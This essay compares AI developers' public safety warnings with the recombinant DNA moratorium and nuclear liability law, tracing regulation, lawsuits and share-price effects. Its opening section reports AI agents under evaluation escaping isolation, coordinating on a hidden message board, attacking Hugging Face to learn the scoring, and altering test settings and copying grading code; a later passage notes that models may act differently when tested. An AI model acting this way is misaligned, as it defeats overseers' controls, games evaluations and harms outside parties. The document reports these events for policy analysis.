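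OpenAI ended up in court over an incident in July 2026. While the company was testing how well its AI agents could hack, some of them broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed it had isolated from one another had been communicating on a message board they were not supposed to have. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly, it seems, to learn how the test was scored.

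Five agents then used what others had done to run commands on OpenAI's research computers, where they changed test settings and copied private grading code. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". On November 16 California sued the company, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

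The incident led to the suit, but OpenAI's earlier warnings could make it harder for the company to defend itself. Anthropic's prospectus lists the same legal risk for the company's own public statements. A warning can therefore cost a developer a good deal after an accident, even if it cost nothing when it was issued.

The US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, confirmed in October that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency wanted documents about incidents, safeguards and privacy. The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. It was using its existing power over unfair and deceptive practices, so whether developers promised more safety than they delivered matters more legally than whether they warned. The same is true of the suit that eight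 state attorneys general brought against OpenAI that month. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not.

### Warnings and incidents as causes

If the warnings affected regulation, they most likely did so through the state safety laws. California passed SB 53 ten months before the Hugging Face attack, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act seven months before it. The Illinois governor signed SB 315 in the month of the attack, but legislators had probably already voted, since their main session normally finishes by the end of May. *Trust but Verify* describes the dangers that SB 53 addressed as hypothetical when the law passed and documented a year later.

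Academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also warned about AI, and they campaigned for SB 1047 while most of the large developers opposed it. Similar laws might have passed even if the developers had said nothing. The developers' warnings probably made the danger harder for legislators to dismiss, but their lobbying seems to have weakened the laws, which became milder at nearly every stage.

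Incidents produced faster action than warnings did. California sued OpenAI four months after the attack, whereas more than two years passed between Altman's testimony and SB 53, partly because a prosecutor can use an existing law and legislators have to write a new one. The suit also seeks payment from OpenAI alone, while the laws that followed the warnings apply to every large developer and cost each of them little.

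## Recombinant DNA: a research moratorium followed by a biotechnology boom

In July 1974, eleven American biologists asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments in genetic engineering, which some of them had helped invent. Laboratories complied. Six years later, a company co-founded by one of the eleven sold shares to the public, and the price more than doubled within an hour. We now know how serious the danger was and how investors fared, which we can't yet say for the AI developers' warnings.

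### What the inventors feared

Recombinant DNA is DNA joined together from different organisms, usually so that bacteria will copy a gene from another species. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot, 1983) describes the steps. Many bacteria carry small loops of DNA, called plasmids, besides their main chromosome. A researcher extracts plasmids, cuts them open with an enzyme, and mixes them with cut DNA from another cell, such as a frog's or a person's. Some of the plasmids close again with a foreign piece inside. The researcher puts these back into bacteria, which copy the foreign gene every time they divide. Bacteria given the gene for human insulin make insulin if they can read the gene.

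The fear arose because most researchers used *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was preparing to splice genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and his student Janet Mertz hoped to grow them in *E. coli*. Mertz described the plan at a summer course, and her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, reports that Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Berg put the work off because he could not be certain that his staff were safe, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

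In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) spliced plasmids and showed that bacteria would copy them. With John Morrow, another of Berg's students, they then showed that bacteria would also copy frog DNA spliced into a plasmid. The method was simple enough for many other laboratories to use.

### The letter, the pause and the guidelines

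In a July 1974 letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists to defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The second would link DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. They also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, to have guidelines written, and called for an international meeting.

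The signatories described the risk as "potential rather than demonstrated" and accepted that scientists would have to postpone or abandon worthwhile work. Cohen studied antibiotic resistance and Berg studied tumour viruses, so both gave up experiments in their own fields. This sacrifice made the letter a stronger signal of concern than the one-sentence 2023 statement on AI, which did not rule out any work.

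According to the National Library of Medicine, every laboratory observed the pause. It covered a narrow range of experiments, and for most of them it ended after seven months, in February 1975, when about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Most were scientists, but company representatives and 16 journalists also came (Cobb, 2025, *Money and murder*). The participants agreed, though not unanimously, to resume most experiments with precautions that matched the estimated risk.

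The NIH issued its rules on June 23, 1976, in the *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines*. They set four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary microbiology laboratory, to P4, where scientists worked through gloves fixed into airtight cabinets. Some experiments also required weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines bound laboratories that took NIH money, and other federal agencies soon adopted them, but private companies did not have to comply.

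### Cambridge and Congress

The scientists could not control how others used their warning. Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, a crowded city whose mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had often quarrelled with the university. The NIH published its guidelines on the day of a heated, televised meeting about the new technology, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015). "Something could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein," Vellucci said, as quoted in Time's *DOOMSDAY*.

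The city council called a moratorium that summer. Scheffler (2025) gives its length as three months in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, while Talbot gives it as six, probably because the council extended it. A board of residents, including a nurse and the owner of a heating oil business, heard more than 75 hours of testimony. It recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few additions. The council agreed in February 1977, though the city still banned P4 work.

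Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and heard more than 100 witnesses. A federal committee wanted a law extending the NIH guidelines to companies. Legislators disagreed about issues including whether a federal law should override stricter local rules, which is also disputed for AI. Many scientists, including Cohen, lobbied against the bills. Senator Edward Kennedy dropped his own bill that September, citing new evidence that the hazard was smaller than people had feared. None of the 1977 bills reached a vote of the full House or Senate, and another attempt failed in 1978.

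### A patent, a start-up and two listings

Commercial interest in the technique began before the letter came out. In May 1974 the *New York Times* reported that the frog experiment might lead to bacterial factories for insulin. Niels Reimers, who handled Stanford's patents, read the article and persuaded a hesitant Cohen to apply for a patent. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, found that Cohen submitted a description of the invention on June 24, a month before the letter appeared with Cohen's and Boyer's names on it. Stanford filed the application in November, during the pause. Reimers later reported a discussion of how filing would look while Stanford was also advising other scientists to "go slow".

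The article that caught Reimers's attention described the benefits but did not mention the hazard, so the warning did not prompt the first commercial interest in this case.

| Year | Warnings and rules | Money |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Berg letter (July) | Stanford files for a patent (November) |
| 1975 | Asilomar conference (February) | Patent office provisionally accepts most of the claims to the process (March) |
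| 1976 | NIH guidelines (June), Cambridge moratorium | Boyer and Robert Swanson found Genentech (April) |
| 1977 | 16 bills in Congress | Genentech announces its first human hormone from bacteria (December) |
| 1978 | NIH relaxes its guidelines (December) | Genentech announces human insulin from bacteria (September) |
| 1980 | NIH sets up voluntary compliance for companies (January) | Genentech's IPO (October) |
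| 1981 | Cambridge revises its rules for industry (April) | Cetus's IPO (March) |

Swanson had recently lost his job at the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins. He and Boyer each put in $500 to start Genentech, and Kleiner Perkins then paid $100,000 for a quarter of it, according to *In Pursuit of Unicorns* (Harris, 2024). The purchase valued the company at $400,000.

The guidelines influenced who won the race to make insulin. Genentech's competitors at UCSF and Harvard wanted to clone the natural human gene, which required a P4 laboratory. Boyer instead hired chemists to build an artificial gene, which was exempt because the restrictions applied to natural DNA that might contain something harmful. One of those chemists, Arthur Riggs, recalled that the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan". Harvard's Walter Gilbert, a founder of the rival company Biogen, had to take experiments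 to a British biological warfare laboratory. Yi argues that without Asilomar, someone else might have made insulin first.

A rule that followed from Boyer's own warning had therefore raised his rivals' costs. Boyer later made a fortune, but the timing suggests that he wasn't planning to when he signed the warning. He signed it nearly two years before founding Genentech, and chose the artificial gene only after the rules were in place.

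Genentech sold a million shares at $35 each on October 14, 1980. According to Genentech, the price reached $88 within an hour and closed at $71.25, though Harris puts the close at $56. A close of $71.25 would be a first-day rise of 104%, six times as large as Anthropic's, and a gain of about $36 million for the buyers.

Cetus, an older company that had taken up recombinant DNA and had Cohen as a scientific adviser, followed with its own IPO in 1981. In its preliminary prospectus that January, it proposed to raise $50 million, according to the drug industry newsletter Pink Sheet. It raised $108 million, more than any previous IPO, and investors valued the company at $500 million.

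It is unclear whether either prospectus warned buyers about dangerous bacteria. Press coverage focused on other subjects. Time's *Genentech, a pioneer in daring DNA research, goes public* called the company's planned products "a cornucopia of blessings for mankind", and the Pink Sheet reported how Cetus would spend the money from its offering. Investors would have learned little from a warning in any case, since newspapers had discussed the hazard for six years.

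Nobody can measure how the 1974 letter affected the value of biotechnology companies, because none had a share price then. By October 1980, the NIH had relaxed its rules, bacteria had made human insulin, and the Supreme Court had ruled that inventors could patent living organisms. Investors could reasonably pay a high price for Genentech without ignoring the scientists' warning, because the scientists themselves were now much less worried.

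### Why the rules loosened

At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts agreed that K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. Biologists also discovered that most animal genes contain stretches that cells must cut out before making a protein. Bacteria cannot do this, so they were unlikely to make working proteins from natural animal genes.

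Researchers could also test the fear directly. In 1979 NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. Critics replied that some of the purified recombinant DNA could still infect mice when injected.

The revised guidelines of December 1978 lowered the required containment for most experiments and exempted some. The NIH then changed them about every three months, and by August 1982 it had exempted many more. Talbot wrote in 1983 that thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant clones without any demonstrated hazard. He was an NIH official defending his agency's decisions, but with so many laboratories involved, a serious accident would have been hard to hide.

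Yi attributes the relaxation partly to commercial and political pressure. By the late 1970s, universities wanted patents, companies wanted products, and politicians increasingly favoured deregulation. The evidence also supported relaxing the rules, so it is difficult to say how quickly the NIH would have acted on the evidence alone.

### Whether companies followed rules that did not bind them

Many companies followed at least some of the rules. By 1983, 51 had registered their safety committees with the NIH. Companies also voluntarily asked for approval before growing more than ten litres of bacteria to make insulin, growth hormone or interferon. But registering a committee did not prove that a laboratory worked safely, and the NIH could not punish companies without NIH grants by withdrawing funding.

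The race for insulin weakened the scientists' restraint less than three years after the letter. The best-documented breach happened at UCSF, which the guidelines did bind. In early 1977 a researcher there cloned rat insulin genes in a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. Yi reports that the team learned of the mistake on February 4, kept working with the clones until early March, and later destroyed them. An observer who spent several months in Boyer's laboratory wrote that it seemed "almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

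Some companies chose their locations to avoid local rules. Genentech settled in industrial South San Francisco partly because it feared other towns would regulate it, and Cetus moved its recombinant DNA work from Berkeley to neighbouring Emeryville. When Emeryville passed rules too, Cetus stayed and hoped the town would not enforce them.

In the Boston area, however, Scheffler found companies that preferred strict rules to none. Biogen looked for an American site in 1980 and chose Cambridge, partly because the city, unlike the surrounding towns, had already had its political fight. The council had accidentally repealed its ordinance in 1978, and Biogen helped revive it. The company accepted inspections and fees but objected to renewing its permit every year, because a refusal could have closed a plant that had cost millions of dollars.

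The Genetics Institute, another start-up, tried neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules on recombinant DNA. About 200 residents came to a meeting. An alderman pointed out that the technique had frightened scientists only five years earlier, and asked how they thought people in Somerville felt about it. The company gave up the site. Opponents could cite the biologists' warning years later, just as the AI developers' essays may turn up in court.

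A company might want regulation because it can make an investment less risky. Suppose a laboratory costs 10 to build and would bring in 15, but there is a 40% chance that angry residents will get it closed before it earns anything. Its expected income is 9, which is less than the building cost, so nobody builds it. If rules that cost 1 to follow reduce the chance of closure to 5%, expected income after that cost is 13.25, and the laboratory is worth building. The company gains even if the rules do not hurt any competitor. Scheffler recounts that banks and landlords later asked the city for proof that a biotechnology company had been through the city's approval process. An AI developer that asks for a single national law could have the same motive.

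### Restraint or self-protection

Berg considered Asilomar a success. He wrote in 2008 that it had allowed "geneticists to push research to its limits without endangering public health". *CRISPR Democracy*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology that quotes him, objects that scientists had no right to assume that research should go to its limits. It argues that they narrowed the debate to the technical risks they knew best, which limited the kinds of regulation that society considered.

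Sheldon Krimsky, who served on the Cambridge review board, made a similar criticism in his 1982 history *Genetic Alchemy*. He recorded that David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the conference by excluding military uses and the genetic engineering of humans from discussion. In *Molecular Politics* (1994), the historian Susan Wright argued that treating the issue as technical kept biomedical researchers at the centre of decisions about it, which suited both them and industry.

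Harris, who worked in the industry, agrees that the scientists wanted to avoid unnecessary legislation, but considers this sensible because guidelines are easier to change than laws when new evidence arrives. The later relaxation of the guidelines supports him on this point, though it does not resolve the critics' complaint about who made the decisions.

Fredrickson, who directed the NIH during the controversy, thought that the scientists had endangered their own freedom by voluntarily restricting themselves. The letter and the conference led to about five years of hearings, local bans and draft laws. The signatories were probably not trying to prevent legislation in 1974, since Congress had shown little interest in the subject before their letter. The charge of trying to prevent legislation better fits the lobbying of 1977.

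### How far the comparison with AI holds

The biologists had less to gain from their warning than AI developers do. Most of the eleven were academics with no company and no claim to the patent, whereas the chief executives who signed the extinction statement on AI were already running AI companies. Several of the biologists, including Boyer and Cohen, acquired commercial interests later. Berg helped found the biotechnology company DNAX in 1980, and Baltimore advised another, Collaborative Research.

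A pause was also easier to keep in recombinant DNA research than it would be in AI. The NIH funded most of the laboratories and could stop funding any that broke the moratorium. A professor who waited seven months might lose a discovery, but not customers. AI developers compete for revenue and have no common funder with that power, and the slowdown that Amodei called for has no end date.

Biologists could measure whether containment worked, for example by counting how many weakened bacteria survived outside the laboratory. Unlike bacteria, AI models may behave differently because they are being tested, since they are getting better at hiding their aims. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had already got around the measures meant to isolate them.

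The evidence of danger has also moved in opposite directions in the two cases. Eight years after the Berg letter, researchers had found no actual harm, and the NIH had relaxed its rules many times. By contrast, AI developers' warnings have become more specific, their models have been involved in real break-ins, and states are still adding safety laws. Genentech's first shareholders bought after the people who had raised the alarm had largely withdrawn it, whereas Anthropic's bought while the company was still telling them that the danger was growing.

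## Nuclear power: liability limits before accidents, share losses after them

The American companies that warned Congress about nuclear power in the 1950s wanted the government to limit what they would have to pay after an accident. Unlike most of the biologists who warned about recombinant DNA in 1974, they had businesses to protect. Congress passed a liability limit in 1957. Economists later measured what investors lost after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011.

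### The warnings of the 1950s

In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own nuclear reactors. Francis McCune of General Electric, which designed them, warned that a major accident could do more damage than a contractor or its insurer could pay for. *Controlling the Atom* (1984), by two Nuclear Regulatory Commission historians, describes what followed. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, let ten insurance executives study its files. In June 1955 they reported that a catastrophe was unlikely but would be more serious than anything else known in industry. Insurers, which had never offered any other industry more than $15 million of cover, then formed pools that together offered a little over $60 million per plant.

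The insurers' refusal to offer more coverage is better evidence of danger than the reactor makers' statements, because an insurer that turns down business gives up premiums. The pools planned to charge $250,000 a year to cover Commonwealth Edison's Dresden plant near Chicago. But insurers also avoid risks they can't estimate, so their refusal did not show that an accident was likely.

The companies became more insistent as Congress took up the subject. In 1955 the president of Consolidated Edison, New York's electricity company, said the lack of insurance would not delay its reactor. A year later he said the company would build the reactor but not put fuel in it until someone solved the problem. In March 1957 McCune told Congress that General Electric would stop work on Dresden if the liability bill failed.

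There was some reason to doubt these threats. When an earlier version of the bill failed in 1956, company representatives privately assured the Atomic Energy Commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, that the delay would not hold up their reactors. Strauss explained in early 1957 that companies were still investing because they expected the bill to pass. But General Electric's threat was more credible than testimony alone, because its civilian reactor contracts included clauses that would halt work if it could not get protection.

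Congressman Chet Holifield argued from the same warning that if "hardheaded insurance companies" would not cover the full risk, the government should first build reactors at remote sites under its own supervision. The warning was therefore a reason to delay the reactor companies' plans as well as to limit their liability. The companies had to persuade Congress that an accident was unlikely enough for them to go ahead, even though it would be too large to insure.

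### The government's estimate of the damage

Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked for an estimate of how bad a nuclear accident could be, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory delivered the estimate, known by its document number, WASH-740, in March 1957. They imagined a reactor about 30 miles from a large city and considered how much radioactive material might escape. If the material left the reactor's core but stayed inside the surrounding building, they expected no injuries to the public. In their worst case, half of the material escaped into the air.

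The consequences of that worst case ranged from 0 to 3,400 deaths, 0 to 43,000 injuries, and $500,000 to $7 billion in property damage, depending on the weather and the size of the particles. The scientists warned that more extreme conditions could do greater damage.

They were much less sure how likely such an accident was. A few experts agreed to guess, and their answers for the worst release ranged from one chance in 100,000 to one in a billion per reactor each year. At $7 billion of damage, the expected loss per reactor was therefore between $7 and $70,000 a year. WASH-740 acknowledged that these probabilities had "no demonstrable basis in fact".

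A 1965 update put the toll of a worst-case nuclear accident at 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion of damage, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*. The Atomic Energy Commission did not release the update until 1973. It was trying to promote nuclear power, so it had a reason to withhold the figures, as an AI developer does when a test of its own product gives an alarming result.

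### The Price-Anderson Act

The Price-Anderson Act became law in September 1957. Private insurers would pay the first $60 million of damage to the public, and the government would pay up to $500 million more. Nobody would owe anything beyond this $560 million, though Congress promised to consider further help for the victims. The Act also protected the companies that designed a nuclear plant and supplied its parts.

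James Ramey, the Joint Committee's staff director, suggested $500 million because it was halfway between zero and a billion dollars, not because it was an estimate of the likely damage. The Atomic Energy Commission preferred no ceiling, so that victims could receive full compensation. But Senator Clinton Anderson, a former insurance agent and one of the Act's two sponsors, thought Congress would not approve an unlimited amount. The final ceiling was 8% of WASH-740's highest damage estimate.

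In 1975 Congress began replacing government money with money from the other reactor owners. The table shows how much each party would pay, in millions of dollars, for an accident that reached the liability limit.

| Year | Private insurers | All reactor owners | Government | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 60 | 0 | 500 | 560 |
| 1978 | 140 | 315 | 105 | 560 |
| 2025 | 500 | 15,760 | 0 | 16,260 |

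According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), if an accident did more than $500 million of damage, the owners of all 95 large US reactors would have to contribute up to $165.9 million per reactor, whoever was at fault. A company with 20 reactors could owe $3.3 billion for a competitor's mistake. The law limits contributions to $24.7 million per reactor each year, so full payment would take more than six years.

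The present ceiling is low compared with the damage from the worst accidents. Fukushima has caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. Because three reactors released radiation there, the US ceiling for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion, about half that amount. People near a plant can't insure themselves against the rest, because US property policies exclude nuclear accidents. Congress extended the system in 2024 so that it can cover any reactor licensed before the end of 2065.

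People living near two nuclear plants that Duke Power was building challenged the ceiling in federal court. In *Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission*, Judge McMillan (1977) found that without the Act companies probably could not obtain the money, parts and engineers for nuclear plants. A Duke executive had testified that he would recommend building even without the Act, but that some suppliers would refuse to take part. A company that sold a few thousand dollars' worth of bolts or valves had little to gain from nuclear power and could lose everything without the Act.

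McMillan ruled that the ceiling was unconstitutional, partly because it encouraged carelessness. The Supreme Court reversed his ruling in 1978. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that licensing remained as strict as before, and that a plant's owner would suffer perhaps the largest losses in an accident. He accepted that any ceiling would be arbitrary, because nobody could know how much damage to expect.

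### What the limit is worth

The limit saves the industry roughly the cost of insuring the damage above it. The government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study, which McMillan discusses, estimated that the worst accident would do $14 billion of property damage and had a one-in-a-billion chance of happening at each reactor each year. On those figures, the damage above $560 million would average only $13 per reactor each year. If the chance were one in a million, the average would be about $13,000. Henry Kendall, a physicist who testified for the residents, thought the study might have underestimated the probability of a major accident by a factor of ten to sixty, but even a sixtyfold increase would not make the average large.

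The insurers' prices imply a much higher value. In 1957 they charged a power reactor at least $1,000 a year for each extra $1 million of cover. At that rate, the government's $500 million of cover would have cost each reactor $500,000 a year, if anyone had been willing to sell it.

Economists' later estimates are also far apart. In 1990 Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put the subsidy at about $60 million a year per reactor before 1982, and $22 million after Congress raised the ceiling in 1988. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes revised the second figure to about $2.3 million in 1998, and in 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000. A large reactor produces roughly 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so the subsidy is worth almost 0.3 cents per kilowatt-hour at $22 million and less than 0.01 cents at $600,000. These estimates depend on the probability of accidents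 that have almost never happened, so there is too little experience to tell which is right.

The Congressional Research Service notes that the nuclear industry still considers the liability limit necessary for building new reactors. If the lowest estimates of the limit's value are right, it is odd that companies insist on it. They may privately think accidents are more likely than official studies indicate, or they may care more about avoiding ruin than about average losses. Critics call the limit an unjustified subsidy. Supporters answer that victims get a guaranteed fund and may be paid faster than through ordinary lawsuits.

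### The engineers who resigned in 1976

On February 2, 1976, Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor, three managers in General Electric's nuclear division, resigned and publicly declared that nuclear power was too dangerous. They gave up good careers after many years at the company, so they sacrificed more to issue their warning than AI developers have for most of their statements.

There seems to be no published event study of the resignations, and one would probably detect no effect on General Electric's share price, because the company also sold jet engines, light bulbs and refrigerators. If nuclear power made up 5% of its value and the resignations destroyed a fifth of that, its shares would have fallen by only 1%, too little to distinguish from an ordinary day's movement. It would have been better to study the shares of electricity companies that were building reactors.

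The engineers then campaigned for Proposition 15, a California ballot measure that would have restricted reactors unless their owners accepted full liability for accidents. About two-thirds of voters rejected it that June. The state legislature had just passed milder laws, one of which barred new reactors until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste. Here too, the regulation that followed a warning was weaker than the engineers who gave it wanted.

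One of Bridenbaugh's concerns was that the containment building around an early General Electric reactor might fail in an accident. Five of the six reactors at Fukushima Daiichi had containments of this design. An investor who ignored the warning in 1976 could have held General Electric shares for 35 years before the 2011 accident there, so a warning that turns out to be partly right can have little effect on a share price for a long time.

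### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and part of its core melted. Very little radiation escaped. Insurers paid the public about $71 million in today's money. This was the largest payout under the Price-Anderson Act, but far less than the first layer of insurance would have covered.

The plant's owner, General Public Utilities, lost much more. Cleaning up the reactor took until 1993 and cost about $1 billion, and the company had to buy electricity to replace the plant's output. It cut its dividend and told shareholders on May 9 that it would go bankrupt without government help, according to *The Impact of "Three Mile Island" Upon Electric Utilities' Cost of Capital*. The liability limit did not protect it from these losses, because the Act covers damage to the public and not to the plant.

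Other reactor owners lost too. *Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island* (Bowen, Castanias and Daley, 1983) examines the daily returns of US electricity companies. According to the review of earlier research in *The effect of the Japan 2011 disaster on nuclear and alternative energy* (Ferstl, Utz and Wimmer, 2012), companies with existing or planned reactors had significantly negative abnormal returns, and those most committed to nuclear power lost more than companies without any. Nuclear companies' shares also became riskier for a long time afterwards.

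In 1983, Joanne Hill and Thomas Schneeweis found a similar result using monthly returns. Nuclear companies had statistically significant losses in March and April 1979, while the losses of other electricity companies were too small to distinguish from chance. The March figure measures the accident's effect imprecisely, because only the last three trading days of March could reflect it.

The change in risk complicates Bowen and colleagues' estimates. Suppose a company's shares used to move 0.5% for every 1% move in the market, but move 0.8% after the accident. If the market then gains 10%, a researcher who uses the old figure expects the shares to gain 5% instead of 8%. The researcher would mistake the extra 3 percentage points for good news about the company and underestimate its loss. *More on the Impact of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident* criticises Bowen and colleagues for relying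 on cumulative abnormal returns.

Investors also seem to have reacted to the prospect of stricter regulation. Bowen and colleagues note that officials tightened the safety rules after the accident and that companies cancelled several planned plants. Aktar (2005), in *A Comparison of the Effects of the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island Nuclear Accidents*, found that companies already in trouble with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission lost more than others. After Three Mile Island, companies with plants near large populations also lost more. Both results are consistent with a fear of stricter regulation, but investors also had more reason to fear an accident at a company with a poor safety record or a reactor near a city. The two effects are hard to separate because the accident caused the policy response, and investors could expect new rules from the first day.

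*The Effect of Three Mile Island on Stock Returns* (Davidson and Thornton, 1985) found that shareholders of the insurers in the nuclear pool suffered no significant loss. This is unsurprising, since many companies shared a modest bill. The cost of compensating the public was not the main reason the nuclear industry lost value.

### Chernobyl

The explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986 damaged no American company's property and created no claims against one. The reactor differed greatly from American designs and lacked their strong containment buildings. If US reactor owners lost value, investors must have expected harm from public opinion, new rules or more expensive borrowing.

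Andrew Fields and Vahan Janjigian found in 1989 that US electricity companies had significantly negative abnormal returns in the 20 days after the accident. According to Ferstl and colleagues, companies without reactors also lost value, but less than nuclear companies did. Rajiv Kalra and colleagues (1993) found the largest losses among companies that got 10% to 20% of their capacity from nuclear power. If fear of nuclear power had been the only cause, the companies that relied on it most should have lost the most.

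Interest rates may explain part of the loss. The average yield on ten-year US government bonds rose by about 0.4 percentage points between April and May 1986. Investors buy electricity shares largely for their steady dividends, so these shares tend to fall when bonds pay more. The rise in yields would have hurt companies with and without reactors, and subtracting only the stock market's movement would leave much of that loss in the estimated effect of Chernobyl.

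### Fukushima

An earthquake and tsunami struck Japan on Friday, March 11, 2011, and cut off the cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Ferstl and colleagues studied 17 alternative energy companies and 31 companies that owned large nuclear plants: nine in Japan, two in Germany, one in France and 19 in the United States. They used returns since January 2008 to estimate how each share normally behaved, adjusting for the market, company size and how cheap the shares were. The table shows average cumulative abnormal returns for March 14–18 and, separately, for March 21 to April 15.

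| Country | Nuclear, first week | Nuclear, next four weeks | Alternative energy, first week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | −9.9% | −15.3% | +3.2% |
| Japan without the plant's owner | −3.0% | −8.9% | – |
| Germany | −6.4% | +1.2% | +39.6% |
| France | −6.3% | +3.7% | +13.4% |
| United States | −3.2% | +1.3% | −0.5% |

The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), lost by far the most. Its daily abnormal returns in the first week add up to about −65%, or a loss of about 54% when compounded. Tohoku Electric, which serves the region the earthquake struck, lost 15%, probably in part because of damage to its own business. The other seven Japanese nuclear companies lost only 1.3% on average that week. They had fallen much further by Tuesday but recovered most of that loss by Friday.

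The next four weeks were worse for these companies, because the argument over who would pay had begun. On April 13, news emerged that the government might cap TEPCO's liability and make other nuclear companies cover part of the compensation. TEPCO's abnormal return that day was +11.4%, while each of the other eight companies lost between 2.1% and 4.2%. Nothing had changed at the damaged reactors, so this is the clearest evidence in any of these studies that investors price liability rules separately from the accident. Despite the rescue, the Japanese government took control of TEPCO in 2012.

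Germany offers a rough way to measure the effect of policy. On March 14, the first trading day after the accident, the German government announced that it would reconsider nuclear power. The two German companies had an average abnormal return of −4.7% that day, compared with −3.1% for the French company and −1.0% for the American ones. If all the companies would have reacted alike without the announcement, it lowered the German companies' returns by between 1.6 and 3.7 percentage points. With only three European companies, that range is little more than a guess. *How policy changes affect shareholder wealth* (Betzer, Doumet and Rinne, 2013) also studied Germany's change of course and found that value shifted from nuclear and conventional energy companies to renewable ones.

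German alternative energy companies gained almost 40% on average, but this is less impressive because most were small solar companies with erratic share prices. One of them, Systaic, had an abnormal return of +96% on March 15 and was in insolvency proceedings by early April.

The American loss of 3.2% was not statistically significant, but this doesn't prove that US investors were indifferent. The 19 companies' abnormal returns had an average correlation of 0.44, so averaging them removes only about as much noise as averaging the returns of two unrelated companies. If each share's abnormal returns had a standard deviation of 1.5% a day, the average loss would have had to reach 4.5% in a week to be significant.

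### Liability and rivals in AI

The nuclear case shows how a firm can profit from a warning without persuading anyone that its product is powerful. In the 1950s, nuclear companies described an accident that no insurer could cover and asked the government to cover losses beyond what insurance would pay. Anthropic makes the same point about insurers in its prospectus, but as a risk to shareholders, not a request for protection. An AI developer that wanted a liability limit could use this point, which was half of the argument that succeeded in 1957.

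Such a limit could be worth more to a large developer than it was to a reactor owner. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance each year of causing $2 trillion of damage. Its shareholders' expected loss is $10 billion a year, because they can lose no more than the company is worth. A $16 billion limit would reduce that to $160 million. It would also give the developer less reason to spend money on preventing the accident, as in Shavell's model of firms that can't pay for all the harm they do.

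A liability limit could also be modeled on the pool of reactor owners. Each owner may have to pay for another's accident, so each has a reason to care how carefully its competitors work. After Three Mile Island, US reactor owners set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants and compares their performance. A similar pool of AI developers would have only a few members, so each would owe a large share of any payout. They might inspect one another more closely, but one catastrophe could bankrupt several of them at once.

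Even without a pool, an accident at one AI developer could lower the value of the others, as Three Mile Island did for reactor owners. The size of those losses is a poor guide to what AI developers would lose, because in 1979 state regulators decided which costs American electricity companies could add to customers' bills and what return their shareholders could earn. Shareholders lost little when regulators let customers pay for safety improvements, but bore the whole cost when regulators refused. AI developers set their own prices, but competition may stop them from passing on new costs.

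Regulated prices also limited what a reactor owner could gain from a more powerful product. A warning about how much energy a reactor held did not lead investors to expect higher profits, whereas a warning about an AI model's abilities can. The nuclear studies are therefore better evidence of what an accident costs a firm than of what the firm might gain from a warning.

Reactors also take years to build and earn nothing until they are finished. General Electric could credibly threaten to stop work on Dresden because the plant was not yet selling electricity, and liability would begin only once it ran. An AI developer that said it could not continue without a liability limit would be harder to believe, since it already sells its models and releases new ones every few weeks. It can also change or withdraw a model within hours, while a reactor owner that learns that its design is dangerous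 may have to spend years rebuilding the plant.

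## How much a developer's warning should be believed

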